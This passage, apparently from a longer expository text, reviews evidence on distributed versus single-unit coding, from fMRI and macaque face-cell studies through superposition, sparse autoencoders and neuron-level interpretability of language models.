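### Overlapping patterns in functional MRI

The best-known evidence for population codes in human object recognition comes from functional MRI. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, scanned six people while they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures. Each person completed 12 runs, each with a 24-second block for every category.

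The researchers selected voxels on the underside of the temporal lobe whose responses differed between categories. For each category, they calculated one response pattern from the even-numbered runs and another from the odd-numbered runs. They checked, for example, whether the even-run pattern for chairs correlated more highly with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the odd-run pattern for shoes. The same-category correlation was higher in 96% of such comparisons, where chance was 50%.

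To test whether the result came entirely from small areas that respond strongly to one category, the researchers removed from each comparison every voxel that had responded most to either of the two categories. Accuracy fell only to 94%. Signals can blur into neighbouring voxels, so they also removed the neighbours. This raised the share of discarded voxels to 58%, and accuracy was still 92%. Using only the region that responded most to faces, they could identify the category 83% of the time, although the result for shoes did not differ reliably from chance.

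Haxby and colleagues concluded that weak responses are part of the representation. They compared this with colour vision, in which a strong response in red-green neurons signals red, while small responses in yellow-blue neurons determine whether the red looks more orange or more violet.

The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher holds that some brain areas specialise in particular categories. In 1997 she and her colleagues described the fusiform face area, which lies on the underside of the temporal lobe and responds more strongly to faces than to common objects, houses or hands. In a reply to Haxby and colleagues, Mona Spiridon and Kanwisher (2002) confirmed that patterns across the wider region distinguish many categories. But they found that the face area, and a similar area for places, carried little information for distinguishing between two categories that neither area prefers.

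Even where such information exists, the brain may not use it. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* cites evidence that stimulating face patches distorts the perception of faces but not of other objects, as expected if these patches are specialised for faces. Brain damage can also leave a person unable to recognise faces. Haxby and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not explain how, but replied that the lesions tend to be large and that nobody had shown that damage to the face area itself was responsible.

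Cowell and Cottrell trained a single computer model on six categories of photographs from an earlier scanning study and applied the same kinds of analysis to its object-coding layer. The model reproduced both Haxby's findings and the apparently contradictory findings of Spiridon and Kanwisher. One kind of brain organisation could therefore produce both sets of results.

Overlapping voxel patterns are also weak evidence about single neurons, because they could arise even if every neuron responded to only one category. Suppose that the mixture of neurons varies from voxel to voxel. A voxel with 60% face neurons, 25% shoe neurons and 15% chair neurons would respond most to faces, but it would also respond more to shoes than to chairs. It would therefore help to distinguish shoes from chairs, even in an analysis that excluded the voxels that prefer either one.

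### Reading object identity from IT neurons

Electrodes avoid most of this pooling. In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) recorded one at a time from more than 300 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys while the animals looked at pictures of 77 objects from eight groups, including toys, foods, vehicles, and human and monkey faces. The researchers trained a linear decoder on some presentations and tested it on single presentations held out from training.

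| Number of sites | Correct group (chance 12.5%) | Correct object (chance 1.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 49% |
| 256 | 94% | 72% |

The information was available quickly. The decoder classified the picture into the correct group 70% of the time using only the spikes from a 12.5-millisecond window that began about 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Each site fired an average of 0.18 spikes in this window, so most sites contributed nothing to any one decision. The decoder also still worked after many neurons and many individual spikes were removed, as expected from the robustness argument.

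In a harder test, the researchers trained the decoder on each object at one size and position and tested it at others. Its accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points. A decoder trained on V1 neurons could also distinguish the original pictures, but it would not generalise to new sizes and positions. The IT decoder performed much worse when the researchers sorted the objects into arbitrary groups. This shows that a linear decoder could not separate just any set of objects from the rest, so the natural groups must already lie apart in the response space.

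Hung and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of sites, and took this as a sign of a distributed code. A simple calculation supports their interpretation. If each neuron responded to just one of 20,000 objects, a random sample of 256 neurons would contain, on average, only one that responded to any of the 77 objects. Each site mixed the spikes of several cells, but even with five cells per site, the sample would cover only about five of the objects. A defender of grandmother cells could answer that monkeys have no dedicated cells for toys and vehicles they have seen only in the laboratory.

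A decoder can succeed without making the same mistakes as a person. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, therefore compared decoders with people on 64 tests. They placed computer models of 64 objects on unrelated natural backgrounds and varied the objects' position, size and orientation to produce 5,760 images. Some tests required telling cars from other things, and others required telling one car or one face from seven others. Each of 104 people saw a share of the images, each for 100 milliseconds, and chose among eight answers.

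The researchers scored each test by

*d*′ = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is how often people reported the target when it was there, the false-alarm rate is how often they reported it when it was not, and *Z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of 0 means guessing and a score of 5 is nearly perfect. People averaged 3.46 for categories, 1.49 for individual cars and only 0.50 for individual faces.

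The researchers then recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two monkeys that viewed the same images. For each test they fitted a weighted sum of average firing rates between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. With about 100 IT sites, the sums' pattern of accuracy across tests matched the human group's as closely as one person's did, for which the typical correlation was 0.93. No readout from V4 matched the human pattern nearly as well. The V4 sums did better than people on some tests in which the view stayed fixed and much worse on tests in which it varied, so adding more V4 neurons could not have corrected the pattern.

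Matching both how accurate people were and which tests they found hard would take more neurons than anyone had recorded. Majaj and colleagues extrapolated that it would take about 529 IT recording sites. They doubled this number because a site with several cells was equivalent to about two single neurons. They then multiplied it by 60 because they had averaged responses over many showings of each image, whereas a person sees it once. This gives roughly 60,000 neurons, compared with about ten million that send signals out of IT.

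The match did not improve when the readout used finer spike timing or correlations between neurons on individual trials, or when the researchers restricted the face tests to sites that probably lay in face patches. Such sites made up 87.5% of the most heavily weighted sites for detecting a face, but only 12.5% of those for telling faces apart. The 12.5% figure is weaker evidence against specialised face patches than it appears, because people were close to guessing on the tests of telling faces apart.

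The experiment shows that a simple sum of IT firing rates is enough to account for human performance on these tasks. It depends on the assumption that monkeys and people see objects alike, and it can't show that either brain computes such sums.

### The axis code for faces

Successful decoding also does not show what each neuron contributes. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* points out that faces differ in many ways at once, and that a decoder could use any of these differences to tell them apart. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, tried to work out how neurons in the monkey's face patches encode facial identity.

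To describe faces with numbers, they first marked 58 landmarks on each of 200 photographs of faces, recording the shape of the face and its features. They then warped each photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions, so that only differences in "appearance", such as skin tone and texture, remained. Finally, they used principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce each face's shape to 25 numbers and its appearance to another 25. Each face thus became a point in a 50-dimensional "face space" with the average face at the centre.

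From this space they generated 2,000 realistic faces and showed them to two monkeys while recording 205 cells, 106 in the middle face patches and 99 in a patch farther forward called AM. For each cell they averaged the coordinates of the faces, weighting each face by the number of spikes it produced. The line from the average face to the resulting point is the cell's preferred axis. Firing rose steadily along this axis from one extreme to the other. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, had already found such ramp-shaped tuning to facial features in a middle face patch. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the rule as

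*r* = **c** · **f** + *c*₀

where *r* is the cell's response, **f** is the list of the face's coordinates, **c** is a list of weights that gives the preferred axis, and *c*₀ is a constant. The dot means that each coordinate is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up.

Suppose face space has only two dimensions, face width (*x*) and skin tone (*y*). Cell 1's response is 10 + 2*x* + *y*, and cell 2's is 10 + *x* − *y*.

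| Face | *x* | *y* | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 12 | 14 |

Cell 1 responds equally to all three faces, although they look quite different, because they lie on a line at right angles to its preferred axis, and moving along that line does not change its response. Adding cell 2's response distinguishes them. If the two responses are 12 and 8, then 2*x* + *y* = 2 and *x* − *y* = −2. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 2, which is face B.

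The axis account predicts that a cell responds equally to faces that differ only in directions at right angles to its preferred axis. This distinguishes it from the rival "exemplar" account, in which each cell has a preferred face and fires less the further a face lies from it in any direction. Chang and Tsao found almost flat responses in the perpendicular directions. They also generated new faces for individual cells during the recording, and each cell responded almost identically to those that differed only in these directions. When they fitted both accounts to the responses of 32 cells, the axis account explained 57% of the variation on average and the exemplar account 42%. Because of random variation in firing, no account could have explained more than about 71%.

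Some AM cells respond to only a few individuals, whichever way the head is turned, so they had seemed to code for particular people. Chang and Tsao found that these cells also had a preferred axis, but fired only to faces near one end of it. This explains why the few faces that drive such a cell may not obviously resemble each other. Cao and colleagues (2025) contrast this kind of coding with that of concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe, which they treat as exemplar coding.

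To reconstruct a face, the researchers solved the equations for all the cells together. They fitted the relation between responses and coordinates on 1,999 faces and used it to estimate the 50 coordinates of the remaining face. The resulting images strongly resembled the faces the monkeys had seen. Given 40 candidates, the method picked the right face about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance.

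Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on the experiment, object that a decoder can succeed with neurons that play no important part in recognising faces. They cite a study in which destroying the region that contains most of the monkey's face patches had only a small effect on recognising individual faces, but severely impaired judging where another animal was looking. They also doubt that monkeys are experts at telling human faces apart. These objections concern whether monkeys use the code to recognise individuals, which the recordings cannot establish.

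Rossion and Taubert also argue that the experiment had no clear standard for failure, since a space with 50 dimensions might fit almost anything. This objection goes too far, because a different 50-dimensional space, which Chang and Tsao built directly from pixel brightness, explained only about 30% of the variation in the cells' responses.

Bowers's objection that the monkeys did not know the faces still stands. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* examined responses to familiar faces. Late in the response, cells in AM and two other areas fired less on average to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but their firing still differed widely from one familiar face to another. Familiarity evidently changes the responses, so an account based on unfamiliar faces is incomplete.

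### Face cells, other objects and changes over time

The axis code describes how face cells distinguish faces, but these cells also respond to other objects. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, showed monkeys hundreds of objects and recorded from cells in and around the face patches. A cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces, and revealed aspects of its tuning that its responses to faces alone did not. Features from artificial networks trained to recognise objects in general could explain this relationship, but colour and simple shape properties could not. Vinken and colleagues therefore see face cells as tuned to general visual features that happen to be common in faces.

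Other results from the same laboratory are consistent with this. Sharma, Vinken and Livingstone (2023), in *When the whole is only the parts*, found that face cells respond to everyday objects in which people see faces, and that the response depends mainly on the object's parts rather than on the face-like whole. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone, in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, report that face cells also respond to the place above a body where a face would normally be, even when something else is there.

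*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, a 2026 study from Tsao's laboratory, tested whether face cells use the same features for faces as for other objects. The researchers described 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects with features from an artificial network, then calculated two preferred axes for each cell, one from its responses to faces and one from its responses to objects. If the cells used one set of features for everything, each cell's two axes should match, but they were unrelated over the whole response.

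Dividing the response into 20-millisecond windows showed why. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, both axes pointed towards features that distinguish faces from other things. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis reversed along these features in 62% of cells in a middle face patch, while the object axis stayed the same. The cells also became sensitive to finer differences between faces. A strong response was not the cause of this switch, because pictures of animal bodies without heads drove the cells more strongly than some faces did but did not trigger it.

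Both sides of the earlier dispute are partly right. The cells first use a general code to detect faces, then switch to a code that applies only to faces to tell them apart. Late responses gave better reconstructions of individual faces when the researchers used many cells, but early responses gave better ones when they used only a few. A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on late ones, and vice versa.

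A readout with fixed weights therefore cannot decode both phases correctly. This complicates the results of Majaj and colleagues, who averaged firing from 70 to 170 milliseconds and so mixed the two codes for faces. They found that narrower time windows did not improve the match with people's performance, but most of their sites lay outside the face patches. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, concludes that researchers should give up strict definitions of tuning as a fixed response to particular stimuli. Researchers can still measure tuning, but they have to specify when in the response they measured it.

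### Mixed selectivity and linear readouts

Neurons that combine several features are hard to label, but the combination can be useful. A neuron has mixed selectivity when its response depends on more than one variable. Suppose a monkey must press a lever for a banana in task A and for a cup in task B, and do nothing otherwise. One neuron signals the object, a second signals the task, and a third fires only for the banana in task B.

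| Object and task | Object neuron | Task neuron | Mixed neuron | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, task A | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Cup, task B | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Banana, task A | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Banana, task B | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

No linear readout of the first two neurons can solve this. Each neuron alone would have to raise the sum above the threshold, so both together would raise it further, and the monkey would wrongly press for the banana in task B. Adding the mixed neuron solves the problem. The object neuron plus the task neuron minus twice the mixed neuron gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the cases in which the monkey should press from those in which it should not.

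The first two neurons place the four conditions at the corners of a square. The mixed neuron lifts one corner out of the plane, so a linear readout can divide the four points into any two groups. The mixing has to be non-linear, because a neuron that simply added the object and task signals would respond with 0, 1, 1 and 2, which the readout could already calculate from the first two neurons.

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues tested this idea in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013). They reanalysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects in order, then either recognise or reproduce the sequence. The combinations of objects, order and task made 24 conditions. The researchers measured how many ways a linear readout could divide these conditions into two groups. The number was close to the maximum on correct trials and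 fell sharply when the monkeys made mistakes, although the objects they had seen could still be decoded. The non-linear part of the mixing accounted for the difference. This links mixed selectivity to behaviour, but it does not prove that losing it caused the mistakes, since inattention could have produced both.

Mixing also makes a readout generalise poorly, because a neuron that responds only to the banana in task B provides no information about how to treat a banana in a new task. In the axis code for faces, by contrast, cells roughly add up the dimensions they are sensitive to, which was about six of the 50 for a typical face cell in Chang and Tsao's experiment. In such a code, 205 cells carry at most 50 independent dimensions, but the same simple rule applies to faces that the monkey has never seen.

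### The population doctrine

Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham, in *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019), and Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden, in *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience* (2021), argue from work of this kind that the population, rather than the single neuron, is the basic unit of computation in much of the brain. The name "population doctrine" echoes Barlow's neuron doctrine. Ebitz and Hayden propose describing mental processes by which parts of the response space a population's activity occupies and how that activity moves through the space over time.

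Much of the evidence on objects fits this view. No single face cell can identify a face, and in the example with the lever no single neuron gives the right answer. But these results do not show that a population does anything that the tuning of its individual neurons can't explain. Hung and colleagues recorded their sites one after another, and Chang and Tsao combined cells from two monkeys, so no brain produced the patterns their decoders used. Majaj and colleagues did record many sites at once, but shuffling the trials to remove any coordination between neurons did not change the match with human performance.

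A critic can argue that a "population" is often just the cells that an experimenter happened to record. Later stages of the brain receive spikes from particular neurons through particular connections, and an explanation has to specify which ones. The axis code supports this argument, because Chang and Tsao discovered it by studying the tuning of individual cells.

The switch in the face patches is the best reply that defenders of the doctrine have. Many cells changed their tuning together in less than 20 milliseconds, and the researchers ruled out several explanations based on the properties of single cells. In a network model, they showed that simple inhibition between neighbouring cells can reverse the preferred axes. If this happens in the brain, what a face cell responds to at a given moment depends on the cells around it, and nobody could explain its tuning by studying that cell alone.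 Blocking the inhibition to see whether the switch disappears would test this directly. Even if the switch did disappear, that would not refute Barlow, because his first dogma already called for explanations in terms of interactions between cells.

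## Single units and superposition in artificial networks

It is difficult to silence one chosen neuron in a monkey's brain, but a researcher can switch off any unit in an artificial network, run the same images again and see which answers change. The dispute over single units and population codes has continued in studies of image-recognition networks and, more recently, of language models, which predict how a text continues.

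### Removing single units

Researchers call the removal of a unit ablation. Ari Morcos and colleagues used it in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) to test whether selective units matter more than others. They trained networks to classify images and scored each unit by

selectivity = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

where *μ*₁ is the unit's average response to the class that drives it most and *μ*₂ is its average response to all the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all of them scores 0. The researchers then removed units and measured the network's accuracy over all classes. Selectivity was a poor guide to how far accuracy fell, and highly selective units mattered no more than the rest.

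Later that year Bolei Zhou, David Bau and colleagues measured accuracy on each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Removing any one unit barely changed overall accuracy, as before, but it substantially lowered accuracy on particular classes. A unit's selectivity predicted this damage well. In a 2020 paper, *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, the same group took a layer of 512 units and removed the 20 that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from about 81% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell by less than one percentage point.

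The two sets of findings are compatible because overall accuracy is an average across classes. Suppose a network is tested on 1,000 classes, with the same number of images in each. Removing a selective unit lowers accuracy on one class by 40 percentage points, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.04 points. Removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy on 40 classes by one point each, which has the same effect on overall accuracy. The two units would be equally important by Morcos and colleagues' measure, although only the selective unit has a large effect on any single class.

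The ski-resort result is closer to Barlow's doctrine than to the grandmother cell, because the class depended on a small group of units. Ablation can miss units that a network uses, because if two units have the same function, removing either one alone may have no effect.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

A unit can be important without being easy to interpret. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated, a property close to what Plaut and McClelland call perplexity. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic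 neurons* gives the usual explanation of the InceptionV1 unit, that cats and cars share no underlying feature and the unit simply came to respond to both.

Superposition is the leading hypothesis about why this happens. It holds that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a cat. The table shows how four units could represent six features.

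| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| House | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shoe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each unit is polysemantic because it helps represent three features. A later layer can still detect a cat by adding units 1 and 2 and checking whether the sum exceeds 1.5. A cat alone gives 2, and any other single object gives 1 or 0. Like other codes with shared units, the scheme fails when two objects appear together. For example, a cat and a shoe turn on all four units.

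This matters less when features are rare. If each object appears independently in 1% of images, only about 0.15% of images contain two or more of them. If each appears in half of all images, 89% do. A network therefore gains from superposition only when its features are sparse. A large layer can also hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has units, so features interfere less than they do in this example. Bricken and colleagues report that in their group's earlier experiments, published as *Toy Models of Superposition*, small networks learned such arrangements when the features were sparse. Two networks may also combine the same features differently, which can lower the measured similarity between them.

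Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways this can happen. In the simplest, one of two units responds to cats plus cars and the other to cats minus cars. Both units are polysemantic, but the network has as many units as features, and the features do not interfere. The features lie along directions that differ from the units' axes.

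Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single unit that is either on or off. Each of four equally common features, A to D, is followed by a different word, and only one feature is present at a time. The network's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives the correct word. If the unit turns on for A only, the network predicts A's word with certainty and guesses among three words otherwise, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic unit, even though no two features are ever active together. Bricken and colleagues concluded from this, and from their own attempts, that forcing only a few units to be active at once would not produce a language model with one feature per unit.

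### Sparse autoencoders

Their alternative was to leave the network as it was and train a second, smaller network to find the features. This second network is a sparse autoencoder. It describes each response pattern **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

where **b** is a constant pattern, **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, with length 1, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder calculates each *f*ᵢ as a weighted sum of the units' responses and sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce two quantities together, the error in reconstructing **x** and the sum of the feature strengths. The second quantity is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero.

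In the four-unit example, the pattern for a cat, 1100, has a length of √2. A single "cat" feature in that direction reconstructs it with a strength of about 1.41. Two separate features, one for unit 1 and one for unit 2, would reconstruct it equally well but with a total strength of 2. The penalty is lower for the single cat feature, so the autoencoder can recover features that no unit represents alone. The autoencoder still cannot determine which pair of objects produced the pattern 1111.

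Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion response patterns from a language model with one layer of 512 units. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers studied one with 4,096 in detail. Many of its features were easier to interpret than the model's units. The researchers took no position on whether such features are the model's actual components or only a convenient description of it.

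The method also has drawbacks. The reconstruction is never exact, so part of the network's activity stays unexplained. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones, and researchers have to train a new autoencoder for each network and layer. These drawbacks were acceptable as long as the units themselves seemed impossible to interpret.

### Image networks and the cat-and-car unit

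Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the case for superposition in InceptionV1. In October 2026 he withdrew that case in a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car unit detects a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts.

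The essay also re-examines the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In 2020, Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues showed that a car unit in InceptionV1 feeds into a set of dog units. They took this to mean that the network stored information about cars across the dog units so that later layers could read it out. Cammarata now reports that no later unit reads that combination of dog units, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

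Cammarata's main experiment concerned InceptionV1's last layer, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no units they could interpret. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training images the same, and found 99 to 100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. Superposition does not easily explain this difference, because a shortage of units should have affected both versions equally.

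Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition is right, a small network that runs out of units should represent unrelated things with the same unit. He reports that the small network's units instead covered broader categories. For example, it had one unit for many kinds of car, while a larger network had a unit for each kind.

The V-shape explanation resembles Vinken and colleagues' account of face cells. If it is correct, the unit should respond to a suitable V shape on its own and stop responding to cats and cars when the shape is removed. A V-shape detector cannot tell cats from cars by itself, so later layers would have to combine it with other units to do so. The unit would then be part of a population code rather than an example of superposition.

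### Single units in language models

None of this carries over directly to language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. In most layers, a large set of units reads from this list, and each unit adds a fixed pattern of numbers to it, multiplied by how active the unit is.

Researchers had long known that some of these units are simple. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) found that many units in the early layers of one model family respond to particular tokens or short token sequences. Most units seemed much harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls that the median unit in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of units.

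Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested the units in a different way. They asked how many a model needs for one narrow task, choosing the verb form that agrees with a subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars *have*". They ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, by their estimated influence on this choice. They kept the top-ranked units, which form a circuit, and held every other unit at its average activity. If *m* is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, then

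faithfulness = (*m* of the circuit − *m* with every unit held at its average) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with every unit held at its average)

A circuit scores 1 if it preserves the whole preference. The researchers also held the circuit's units at their average values and left the other units alone, which should remove the preference if the circuit is complete. A circuit of about 200 units came close to passing both tests perfectly, which is roughly the number of sparse-autoencoder features needed.

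Earlier comparisons had favoured the learned features for two reasons. They had used a noisier method to rank the units, and they had measured a layer's output after adding the units' contributions together, which made circuits about 100 times larger. The non-linear function acts on each unit separately, so the units' own axes matter to the computation in a way that the axes of the summed output do not. In a second task, the model had to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. Small groups of units corresponded to the separate steps, and changing their activity changed the answer.

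The 200 units in a small circuit for one task could have other jobs in other sentences. To investigate how many jobs units have, Cammarata surveyed Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba. Units in such models can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and he calls each direction a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Counting poles makes the result look somewhat cleaner than counting units would, because a unit with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

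Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which the range of things a unit detects grows by small steps during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained unit might think that the things it responds to were unrelated.

The essay's technical companion is *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of units, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers traced which earlier units drive a given unit and which later ones use its output, and grouped that unit's activations into "modes",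 so that the activations in each mode work in the same way. Most units had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

The researchers also tested written descriptions of the units. A second model, given only a unit's description, could tell passages that activate the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write new text that activated the unit more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The researchers then switched a unit off and replaced its strong activations with values that the second model predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

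Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge a unit by what it adds to the model's output rather than by what activates it. They read this contribution with the J-lens, which measures how a small change in one layer typically affects the last layer and translates the effect into the tokens that become more likely (Elie, *J-space, open models*).

One unit in a version of Llama 3.1 8B is active both for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, so the unit looks polysemantic from its input, but in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not rule out a unit contributing many different concepts on different occasions.

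Bowers's distinction between what a neuron responds to and what it codes for is easier to test in artificial networks, because researchers can trace what later layers do with a unit's signal. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of these units represented concepts related to the fact. Although the units could be interpreted individually, the fact was spread across them, so the results do not support the idea that each fact has its own grandmother cell.

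### What counts as one job

The estimate of 90% depends on how broadly a researcher defines a job. One unit in Cammarata's survey responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A researcher could count nearly all of this as one job, "the *Titanic* and its era", or count three jobs under a stricter definition. In other cases, an apparently unrelated job turned out to be predicting that the word "boat" was about to appear. The researchers' tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

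Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with such choices and treats it as a rough guide. His critics consider this flexibility a more serious problem than he does. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. *NeuronScope* (2026) assumes, unlike Cammarata, that many units respond to several distinct and often unrelated patterns, and argues that a single description of such a unit is bound to be vague. The same difficulty arose with the Jennifer Aniston neuron.

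Testing a description on new text reduces this freedom, so Tigges and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence than a count of jobs. But random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues describe a unit that responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. The description "places in the western United States" is too broad for this unit, but it would usually distinguish the unit's text from random passages. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. Predicting the unit's activity token by token is also harder, but they tested this only on strong activations.

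Weak activations are the other main difficulty. Cammarata's survey and Tigges and colleagues' experiments both give most weight to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues justify this by showing that the model loses little without the weak ones. But the 2.9% rise is an average over a lot of text and, as with the ski resorts, a small average loss could hide serious damage to a few rare subjects. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) also links different concepts to different ranges of a single unit's activation. It finds that changing only one range alters the chosen concept and damages others much less than switching off the whole unit does. If so, a moderate activation can mean something different from a strong one. Haxby and colleagues made a related argument about weak responses in the human brain.

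*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* proposes that a model's basic unit should account accurately for the model's activity and remain clear across different texts. It rejects both single units and learned features as the basic unit because it finds that neither fully meets both requirements.

### How many units each prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from one model. In November 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by inneratom-ai, applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models, including 17 "dense" ones, which use all their units for every token. For each model, the study measured how many of the strongest activations had to be kept to stay within that limit.

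In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their units. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many units, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Smallest and largest model, in parameters | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
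| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of activations kept in Goodfire's own model also depends on which ones are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts, but left intact a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share kept was about 18%. Ranking all the active units together reduced this to 12%.

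Mixture-of-experts models raise another problem because a router decides which tokens each expert receives. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that units looked unusually selective only when measured on the tokens routed to them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the units look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. An IT neuron's sparseness score similarly depends on which images the experimenter includes. inneratom-ai did not run the clustering check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

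These counts are compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuit of about 200 units, because that circuit only had to preserve a preference between two verb forms, with all other activity held at its average, whereas inneratom-ai's units had to preserve the model's predictions about every possible next token. Waydo and colleagues' estimate for concept cells is similarly a tiny share of neurons that still amounts to millions. Even if every unit in the largest Gemma 3 model had one clear function, a full account of a single prediction could involve more than 250,000 units.

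## How representational similarity analysis works

Researchers can't compare a network with a brain unit by unit to find out whether they represent objects in the same way. A layer of the network may have thousands of units, while a probe records a few hundred neurons and a scanner records only voxels. Nobody knows in advance which unit should correspond to which neuron, or whether any does. The same problem arises when comparing two people, a person and a monkey, or recordings from electrodes and scanners.

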